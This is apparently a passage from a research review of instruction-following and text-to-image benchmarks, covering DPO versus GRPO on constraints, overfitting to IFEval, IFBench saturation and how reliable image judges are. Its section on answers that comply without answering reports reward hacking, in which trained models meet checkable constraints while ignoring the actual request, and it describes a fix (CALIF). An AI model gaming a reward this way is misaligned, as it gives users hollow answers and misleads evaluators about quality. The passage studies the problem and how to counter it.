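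Feuer and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. They also concluded that supervised tuning mattered more than preference tuning for these measures. Those judges are now old, and Tulu 3 is a partial counterexample, because its DPO stage improved its IFEval score by a clear margin. But Tulu 3's developers had made synthetic data specifically for instruction following, so the improvement may not be typical of tuning on general preferences.

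### Preference pairs built for constraints

A fairer test of preference tuning uses pairs in which the preferred answer meets every constraint and the rejected one misses at least one. Pyatkin and colleagues built 31,751 such pairs by having five models answer prompts with up to five constraints and checking the answers with programs. They then trained Tulu 3 8B on the same prompts with either DPO or GRPO, starting from either the supervised model or the DPO model.

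| Test | Starting model | Before | DPO on constraint pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Supervised | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | DPO | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| IFBench | Supervised | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| IFBench | DPO | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

The "before" scores come from a separate comparison and may use looser scoring, so the small drop from 81.1 to 79.7 means little. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is more reliable. GRPO scored higher all four times, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only 1 to 3 on IFBench, where the margin of error is about 7 points. This is good evidence that GRPO teaches familiar constraints better than DPO does, but only weak evidence that the advantage extends to constraints in general.

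IFEval also hides a difference between the two GRPO models that started from the DPO stage. The one in this experiment scored 89.7 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench, while the one in the previous subsection scored 92.2 and 44.6. The gap is 2.5 points on the easier set and 14 on the harder one, although differences in scoring could account for some of this.

DPO did worse partly because correct answers to hard prompts are scarce. The best of the five models met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which made it hard to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same prompt. GRPO can learn from partly correct answers because its reward gives partial credit.

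In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning Through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (2025), Joongwon Kim, Goyal and colleagues generated 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 checkable constraints and varied the response pairs used for preference tuning. Training on moderately difficult prompts worked better than training on very hard ones, even when the test prompts were more complex. Pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and a mix of both often worked best.

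This does not necessarily conflict with Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that five or six constraints per prompt are better than three. They used GRPO in that experiment, and preference tuning has the additional problem of finding a good answer to prefer. Six IFEval-style constraints may also be only moderately difficult.

Developers use preference tuning for constraints. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety, with hand-annotated pairs for the constraints. It lists length control as a typical success. Length is one of the most familiar constraints, so this fits the pattern of preference tuning working well on ordinary requirements. It doesn't show whether preference tuning helps with several unusual constraints at once.

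### Is the gap between IFEval and IFBench overfitting?

The gap alone can't show that models overfit to IFEval's constraint types, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained on the 29 IFTrain types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. Training on IFEval's types therefore helps mainly with IFEval, as we would expect if models overfit to them.

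In another experiment, they left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time. Leaving out length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out case or format made almost no difference. Format was already at 94% before this training, so practising it could add little. Length and keywords had much more room to improve, and practising the other categories didn't fully make up for leaving them out. Together with the earlier result that models did worse when the numbers in a constraint fell outside the training range, this is good evidence that part of what models learn is specific to the constraints they practise.

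Comparisons between models suggest the same thing. Before the training on constraints, Tulu 3 8B beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval by 81.1 to 74.7 but trailed it on IFBench by 25.2 to 31.3. If IFBench were just a harder version of IFEval, we would expect the same model to lead on both. However, the six-point difference on IFBench is within the margin of error, and the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways.

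Pyatkin and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they trained two models on constraints. One had already been through post-training, and the other was a base model that had only been pretrained. They gave the base model a format for reasoning before its answer.

| Model family | IFEval, post-trained start | IFEval, base start | IFBench, post-trained start | IFBench, base start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
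| Llama 3.1 (Tulu 3) | 92.2 | 88.2 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

In all three families, starting from the post-trained model gave the higher IFEval score, but starting from the base model gave the higher IFBench score. Someone choosing a recipe by IFEval would therefore pick the one that does worse on unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' advantage on IFBench to reasoning, and those models also had an output limit five times as long (10,240 tokens instead of 2,048). Either could help more with an unfamiliar constraint, which a model has to work out, than with a familiar one. Starting from the base model has an obvious drawback, because the Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

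*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* also provides evidence against reading too much into a small IFBench gain. It reports on two base models trained only on maths problems, with a reward for the correct final answer.

| Model trained on maths | IFEval, one attempt | IFBench, one attempt | IFEval, any of 32 | IFBench, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +6.5 | +3.2 | −9.8 | −6.7 |
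| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.9 | +1.6 | −11.4 | −3.7 |

The maths training contained none of IFEval's constraints, yet IFEval scores rose by two to five times as many points as IFBench scores. In Tulu 3's DPO stage, the ratio was less than two. A general improvement can therefore raise IFEval scores more than IFBench scores, even without practice on IFEval's constraints. Pretraining may have included similar constraints, but the maths reward did not target them.

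The last two columns give the change in the share of prompts that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. That share fell in every case, although training made a typical attempt better. The image models trained on GenEval's reward showed the same pattern. Each model had a single training run, so the numbers are approximate.

Difficulty can change even when the type of constraint stays much the same. In a second version of IFBench, the model is given a request and a finished answer, and must rewrite the answer to fit a constraint. After training on ordinary single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 45.9% of the standard prompts and 71.7% of the rewriting prompts. Adjusting an answer may be easier than writing one while obeying the constraint. But the version trained from the base model passed slightly fewer of the rewriting prompts (50.0%) than of the standard ones (55.8%), so rewriting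 isn't easier for every model.

Overfitting to IFEval's constraint types seems real, but nobody has measured how much of the 56-point gap in Tulu 3's scores comes from it. A good test would be to write a large pool of constraint types, split it at random, train on one half and test on both. The halves would be equally hard on average, so any gap would come from familiarity with the trained types.

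### IFBench in 2026

Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench when it came out, but they no longer do. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, removed IFBench from its overall index of model ability in June 2026 "due to saturation", less than a year after IFBench's release, but still runs the test on new models. In late 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

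These scores are not perfectly comparable with those from 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they come from 294 single-turn prompts with five answers each, scored loosely. Loose scoring raises scores somewhat, but it can't plausibly account for more than 30 points.

The leading models on IFBench score too close together to rank. With 294 prompts, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 2 points, and repeating each prompt five times doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. A high score also no longer indicates a strong model overall. MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the June index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, but it is tied for second on IFBench.

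Models have certainly become better at IFBench's constraints, but it is less clear that they have become better at unfamiliar constraints, because IFBench's are no longer unfamiliar. Pyatkin and colleagues published the IFBench prompts and checking programs along with IFTrain and an effective training method. Their own 8-billion-parameter model gained 19 points from this method, which takes about a day for 2,000 training steps. Developers can benefit from practice on related constraints without training on the test itself.

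The 2025 conclusion that the best models can't satisfy constraints like these is therefore out of date. Its other claim, that a high score on known constraint types is weak evidence of performance on unknown ones, may still be right. The 2026 scores can't test it, because that would take constraints that developers haven't seen.

### Answers that comply without answering

A model can also get a high IFBench score while ignoring the actual request. The over-trained model's answer to the flower shop problem is an extreme case, because a long enough string of highlighted keywords can satisfy all four constraints in that prompt.

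Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found milder versions of this in leading models. Three judge models rated how well each output answered the request, ignoring the constraint, on a scale from 1 to 10. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request alone, it gave a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which counts as a success on IFBench but which the judges rated 2.00.

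Among the models tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers under the constraint. All of them answered well without it, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. The OLMo 3 family showed the same trade-off. Its developers released models from before and after training on checkable rewards, and in all three pairs the later model had higher compliance but lower answer quality.

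Obeying a strange constraint usually makes an answer somewhat worse. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word can't be very good, and a model that ignores the constraint will write a better one. To see whether this explains the whole loss in quality, Yoon and colleagues trained five models (four versions of Qwen3, and Tulu 3 8B from the DPO stage) and sorted the results by whether each output passed before and after. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts that went from failing to passing, and by 1.26 on prompts that passed both times. The constraint can't explain the second loss, because the models had already satisfied it with better answers before this training.

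### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair this by adding a reward model. If an answer earns some reward from the checking programs, it gets 1 extra point when the reward model rates it above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. Tulu 3 8B then scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the 33.5 it started with, but only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, compared with 92.2 and 44.6 without the reward model. It kept nearly half of the gain on IFEval but only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. Besides the reward model, a shorter training run may also have contributed to the smaller gains.

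Yoon and colleagues' alternative, CALIF, doesn't need a reward model. It uses the probability that the starting model would give an answer to the request without the constraint, averaged over the answer's tokens on a logarithmic scale. An answer that has nothing to do with the request gets a very low value. The method works in three steps:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The values of these two answers set a lower and an upper limit.
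2. During training, programs check each new answer and give a reward equal to the share of constraints it meets.
3. An answer whose value lies between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint. Below the lower limit it keeps its reward without a bonus, and above the upper limit it gets nothing.

Suppose the limits are −2 and −1, and an answer meets one of two constraints. It earns 0.6 if its value is −1.5, 0.5 if its value is −4, and 0 if its value is −0.5.

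The upper limit is there because very predictable text also gets a high value. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded high values without this limit, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, with much repetition, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

| Average of five models | IFBench | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checkable rewards only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
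| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps less than half of the IFBench gain but avoids the loss of quality. Tests with other kinds of constraint help to show how much of the larger gain was worth having, and so whether this is a good trade. Yoon and colleagues used three test sets in which a model judges the output against a list of requirements, including some on content and style that no simple program can check. The table shows the results for Tulu 3 8B.

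| Test | Before | Checkable rewards only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall pass rate | 27.7 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| AdvancedIF, individual requirements | 70.4 | 65.6 | 73.3 |
| FollowBench, all-correct | 65.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| FollowBench, per-constraint | 75.4 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| ComplexBench, format | 51.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| ComplexBench, wording | 58.5 | 54.2 | 63.8 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | 60.8 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
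| ComplexBench, usefulness | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

Training on checkable rewards alone clearly helped only with format, the skill closest to the training constraints, and six of the eight scores fell. So this kind of training carried over well from IFEval's constraint types to IFBench's, but badly to requirements that a program can't check. Across all five models, training on checkable rewards alone improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40.

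Training on checkable rewards alone did less damage to the strongest of the five models, Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on, which improved from 41.1 to 44.6 on AdvancedIF and from 67.7 to 68.9 on FollowBench's all-correct score. A broader checker may also prevent the damage. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined checking programs with a large reasoning model that judged the requirements the programs couldn't. They trained two models on about 22,000 prompts and report gains on several instruction-following tests, including on constraints absent from the training data, with no loss of general ability.

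## How demanding real prompts are

Low scores on a hard evaluation set matter if people make similar requests, or if the scores predict failures on the requests people do make. Real requests to language models often contain more constraints than IFEval's prompts do. Image prompts in public logs are longer than most test prompts, but much of their text describes style.

### Requests to language models

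*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collects real requests with several constraints from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of chatbot conversations. The current version has about 7,000 requests and 24,731 distinct constraints, or about 3.5 per request. IFEval averages 1.5, and about 90% of its prompts have one or two. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time and failures were independent, it would fail about 8% of IFEval's prompts, compared with about 16% at 3.5 constraints per prompt.

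WildIFEval includes only requests with several constraints, so it can't show what share of all requests count as easy. *ComplexIF* (2026), an evaluation set for longer conversations, argues that real requests often combine several constraints and mix format rules with instructions about content. The requests in WildIFEval fit that description, but the share of ordinary chats that do is unknown.

Instructions written by developers are far more demanding. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a set of 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications (programs in which a language model carries out tasks). The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, which cover tools, conditions, formatting and safety. A model that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time would follow about 54% of such instructions completely. The average number of constraints is close to the maximum in Vasileva's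 test, although an instruction about a tool is probably easier to follow than one that requires sentence lengths to form a palindrome.

### What people ask image models for

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that, in logs from 2022, Midjourney prompts averaged 27 terms, with a median of 20, and Stable Diffusion prompts averaged 30, with a median of 26. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) found a similar median of 23 words in Stable Diffusion prompts for pictures of men and women.

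The Stable Diffusion prompts in Xie and colleagues' study come from *DiffusionDB* (2022), which has 1.8 million different prompts. The most common lengths are only 6 to 12 tokens, but there is a spike at 75 because many users wrote longer prompts, which the model cuts off at that length.

By length alone, most DiffusionDB prompts are easier than those in Imag-Eval, whose easy group averages 69 tokens. *PromptMap* (2025) reports that DiffusionDB prompts average 38.0 tokens, with a standard deviation of 22.3, so at least 65% must be shorter than 69 tokens, whatever the shape of the distribution. The DiffusionDB average is still about three times that of T2I-CompBench.

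The logs don't record atomicity or compositional load, so the share of easy prompts by those measures is unknown, but the wording suggests it is high. Xie and colleagues classified the 50 most frequent terms and found 25 about form, such as "detailed" and "painting", but only 9 about the subject. "Detailed" appears in 30% of the Stable Diffusion prompts and "artstation", the name of an art website, in 22%. None of the classified terms specifies a number of objects, although such requests could be spread over many less frequent words.

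*DynEval* (2026) sorts image prompts into nine categories. One of its examples uses 29 words to describe a young woman reading in a café, including a coffee cup on a table, the lighting and the depth of field. The prompt's compositional load is only about 5 (the woman, the book, the cup, the table and one position), while the three words "seven purple flamingos" have a load of 14.

These logs may understate what people want now. Image models in 2022 were bad at counting and spelling, so users had little reason to ask for exact numbers or a sign with an address on it.

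### Hard prompts from photograph descriptions

In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested four commercial image models on detailed descriptions of real photographs. They proceeded in five steps:

1. For each of about 7,000 photographs, they joined two human-written descriptions into one prompt.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated each prompt's difficulty from 1 to 10. Exact counts, legible text and many attributes or positions raised the rating.
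3. They selected 48 prompts rated 9, the highest rating that any prompt received. Many prompts tied at the top, so they chose among them at random.
4. Each image model drew one image per prompt. GPT-5.4-Pro then looked at the prompt and the image and wrote four to eight weighted requirements, along with a weighted list of possible faults.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which requirements the image met and which faults it had.

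An image's score is the weight of the requirements it meets minus the weight of its faults, as a percentage of the total weight of the requirements. Negative scores count as zero. One prompt describes a car-shaped mailbox with four tires and the address "1118 PRINTERY RD." FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. The image earned 44 of 54 points and lost 17 for garbled small text, broken geometry and an invented element, so it scored (44 − 17) / 54, or 50%.

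| Model | Score | Unmet requirements per image | Faults per image | Most common unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Counts (9), positions (7) |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Counts (8), missing elements (4) |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Missing elements (24), text (12) |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | Text (20), counts (12) |

The two best models did well for such demanding prompts. Each prompt had four to eight requirements, and the models missed half a requirement on average, so they met roughly 88% to 94% of the requirements. At least about half of their images must have met every requirement, although some of those had other faults.

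The 2.5-point lead of Gemini 3 Pro Image over FLUX.2 is too small to mean much. Gemini scored 100 to FLUX.2's 50 on the mailbox prompt, but 43.8 to FLUX.2's 85.5 on a prompt for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the average difference over 48 prompts has a standard error of 4.3 points.

Abdoli and colleagues argue that hard prompts reveal differences between models that average prompts hide. They didn't test the same four models on easier descriptions from the same collection, so their results can't show that difficulty caused the 21.5-point spread. Also, no people checked the judge's verdicts, the judge belongs to the same family as the winning model, and GPT-5.4-Pro saw each image before writing its requirements. The paper states that all four models drew the mailbox's address correctly,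 but its table lists a failure for Ideogram because of a missing digit.

The prompts are more natural than ones asking for flamingos behind croissants, but people wrote them to describe existing photographs, not to request new images. For example, someone who wants a picture of a swimming competition may not care which blocks the boys stand on.

### Denser prompts

T2I-CoReBench (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Easier Painting Than Thinking*) requires much more in each image. Its 1,080 prompts average 170 tokens, with an average of 12.5 yes/no questions for each. Three language models wrote the prompts, and people checked them. A third of the set tests composition, or drawing what the prompt explicitly describes. The rest tests reasoning, such as working out that a tomato squeezed in a fist will burst.

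Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) had the best overall score of the 38 models. The score is per-constraint accuracy, so the last column estimates how often every constraint in the category would be met if failures were independent.

| Composition skill | Elements per prompt | Nano Banana Pro | Everything right, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects | About 25 | 91.9% | 12% |
| Several attributes of one subject | About 20 | 85.5% | 4% |
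| Several relations | About 15 | 83.4% | 7% |
| Written text | About 15 | 98.1% | 75% |

Seedream 4.5 did slightly better on attributes, at 87.1%. A model can therefore get five attributes in six right and still almost never satisfy a prompt with 20 of them. But few people write prompts this dense, and those who do may not notice one wrong attribute out of 20.

T2I-CoReBench's text score covers the text requested in the prompt, while Abdoli and colleagues also penalised illegible writing that nobody had requested, such as small print in the background. This difference helps explain the apparent conflict between the score and their finding that garbled text was the most common fault in the same model's images.

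### Templates against human writing

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) built *SANEval* with two kinds of prompt. The simple split has about 5,000 prompts that a program filled in from lists of objects, attributes, numbers and positions. People wrote the 250 prompts in the hard split, which include metaphors, dense scenes and unusual combinations. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

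| Model | Simple | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 49.9 | 36.7 | 13.2 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 49.3 | 40.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT Image 1 | 47.6 | 29.4 | 18.2 |
| Nano Banana | 47.4 | 38.3 | 9.1 |
| Imagen 3.0 | 43.7 | 32.1 | 11.6 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 42.1 | 29.2 | 12.9 |

Every model did worse on the human-written prompts than on the template prompts, and 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. GPT Image 1 fell from third to fifth. If the scores are right, tests that use template prompts underestimate how hard human-written prompts are to follow.

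SANEval's scores are not reliable enough to settle that. Four people rated 500 images, and the correlation between their average ratings and SANEval's scores was only 0.222 when the averages were rounded and 0.104 when they weren't. The raters agreed closely, so inconsistent ratings are unlikely to explain the low correlation. SANEval uses a language model to extract the requirements and a detector to find the objects, and an object the detector misses scores zero. Metaphors and crowded scenes could plausibly cause more mistakes at both stages, which would lower scores on hard prompts even if the images were equally good.

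### The argument that scaling cannot fix composition

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in the survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that making image models larger won't solve these failures. They focus on counting, positions and negation (leaving something out, as in "a vase with no flowers"). Their argument has three parts:

- **Training data.** Explicit negation appears in only about 0.4% to 2.5% of captions in several popular datasets. Fewer than 2% of samples show more than five of something, so combinations of negation, counts and positions are rarer still.
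- **Architecture.** Attention, the mechanism that relates parts of the prompt to parts of the image, works with continuous weights. It has no separate step for counting objects or checking a logical condition.
- **Interference.** Constraints are harder to meet together than their separate success rates suggest.

They measure interference by dividing the rate at which a model satisfies all the constraints together by the product of its success rates on each one separately. In their hypothetical example, a model succeeds 70% of the time on each of three constraints. If those successes were independent, the model would satisfy all three 34% of the time, but interference lowers this to about 20%, for a ratio of 0.58.

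In ConceptMix, DALL-E 3 completed 8% of the longest prompts instead of the expected 51%, a ratio of 0.16, so interference was severe in that model.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The table gives average composition scores for several model families in T2I-CoReBench that have a smaller and a larger model.

| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | 8 billion | 41.5 |
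| BLIP3o | 4 billion | 28.5 | 8 billion | 30.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 1 billion | 35.5 | 7 billion | 40.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 4 billion | 68.4 | 9 billion | 78.0 |

Quadrupling the size of Stable Diffusion 3.5 barely improved its score, which supports Vatsa and colleagues. But the older FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, scored 48.6, well below a FLUX.2 model a third of its size. Something other than size, probably better training data and text encoders, greatly improved composition. The newer models still rely on attention, so the architecture doesn't seem to be the barrier that the survey describes. Training with Flow-GRPO also enabled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place objects correctly without changing its architecture.

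Vatsa and colleagues add that satisfying many constraints at once is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of constraints grows. But this describes the worst case, and a prompt with three kinds of object usually has many acceptable layouts. Their argument is stronger for negation, which GenEval 2 and T2I-CoReBench's composition categories don't directly test.

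### Do the judges cause the low scores?

Vatsa and colleagues note that automatic scores match human judgments poorly on prompts with many constraints, as happened with ConceptMix's judge. An unreliable judge could make a harder prompt set look more difficult than it is.

However, the steep drop on GenEval 2 appeared in scores from human annotators, so automatic judges can't fully explain it. Scoring each constraint separately also limits the effect of a judge's mistakes, because one wrong verdict doesn't fail the whole image. Random mistakes mostly make differences between models harder to detect, but a judge biased towards one model's images can reverse a ranking.

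### Rewriting the prompt first

Many products rewrite users' prompts, so a test that uses the original wording can underrate them. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite T2I-CoReBench's reasoning prompts to spell out what the image should show.

| Model | Reasoning score, original | Reasoning score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-Image | 69.0 | 79.9 |
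| Nano Banana | 73.6 | 78.2 |

Rewriting the prompts cut the gap between the best and worst of these models from 29 points to 14 and put GPT-Image ahead of Nano Banana. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in how well the models worked out what to draw. But models still drew round wheels when the rewritten prompt explicitly asked for square ones.

Rewriting prompts can also do harm. BAGEL has a mode that reasons about the prompt and rewrites it before drawing. This mode raised its reasoning score from 34.1 to 41.9 but lowered its composition score from 46.4 to 39.6, possibly because the rewritten prompts left out details. Even with rewriting, the top score in GenEval 2's human study was 35.8%. A test should use rewriting if the product does, but rewriting is not a reason to dismiss hard prompts.

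### Fresh prompts instead of a fixed set

Developers can tune a model to any public prompt set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *DynT2I-Eval* to make this harder by generating new prompts continuously. They broke 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subjects, settings, camera angles and logical constraints. To test how well images match their prompts, the system combines a subject, a constraint and one supporting detail. A language model turns them into a natural prompt and a checklist. About a trillion combinations are possible, at four levels of difficulty:

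| Tier | Main constraints |
|---|---|
| Easy | Attributes, actions and states |
| Medium | Adds counts and short written text |
| Hard | More positions, with counts and short text |
| Hard long-text | Long written text |

A judge model compares each pair of images for the same prompt twice, with the order swapped the second time. Its verdict matched the human one in 84.67% of 150 sampled comparisons. The system ranks models separately on matching the prompt, technical quality and beauty. The beauty ranking would have been a very poor guide to how well models followed prompts. Among 12 models, Stable Diffusion XL came second for beauty but last for matching the prompt, while FLUX.2-klein-9B came ninth for beauty and first for matching the prompt.

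Wang and colleagues drew four sets of 500 prompts from the same generator. They tried 26 combinations of generation settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and picked the one that scored best on the first set. With VQAScore as the judge, that combination ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the other three. A gain on 500 prompts can therefore be largely accidental, even when new prompts come from the same source.

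The experiment didn't involve training, which is the greater threat. Fresh prompts stop a developer from memorising the test, but the developer can still train a model on the prompt generator's format. Researchers who trained on GenEval 2's templates greatly raised scores on the benchmark without using its official prompts. A dynamic test therefore also needs new kinds of constraint from time to time, and some prompts written by people who have never seen the generator.

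### Does difficulty change the order of models?

Easy prompts would be enough for choosing between models if harder prompts lowered every model's score but left the ranking unchanged. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, provide some evidence that the ranking mostly holds. In their system, MT2IE, a vision-language model writes a starting prompt and then adds an object, attribute or position four times. One example starts with a dog chasing a ball in a park and ends with a frisbee, a bird, a walker and a bench added. Average scores fell at each step for all four models in this part of the study.

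They then ranked eight image models on 20 such prompts and compared the result with the ranking from GenAI-Bench's 1,600 human-written prompts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.857, meaning that 26 of the 28 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both rankings average over easier and harder prompts, so they don't compare easy prompts with hard ones. The eight models also ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux, and large differences are easy to reproduce. One baseline is also odd, because 20 random GenAI-Bench prompts scored with VQAScore gave a tau of −0.64, and a random sample should usually agree with the full set it came from.

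*WildBench*, by Lin, Deng and colleagues, supports a similar conclusion for language models. Scores on its 1,024 challenging tasks from real users correlate at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers. However, both measure overall answer quality, and a ranking by how many constraints models meet could differ.

Six image models appear in both GenEval's 2025 human audit and T2I-CoReBench, so we can compare easy and hard prompts more directly. The last column averages the scores for objects, attributes and relations. It leaves out written text because GenEval doesn't test it.

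| Model | GenEval, human score | T2I-CoReBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 93.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 75.5 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 58.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 50.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 54.3 |

The top three models stay in the same order, while the bottom three, whose GenEval scores were too close to separate clearly, reverse. The gaps between models change more than their order. Bagel trails Qwen-Image by 5 points on GenEval and by 17 on T2I-CoReBench, even though GenEval fails an image for a single mistake and T2I-CoReBench gives partial credit. A user could reasonably treat the two models as close for simple pictures, but not for long, detailed prompts.
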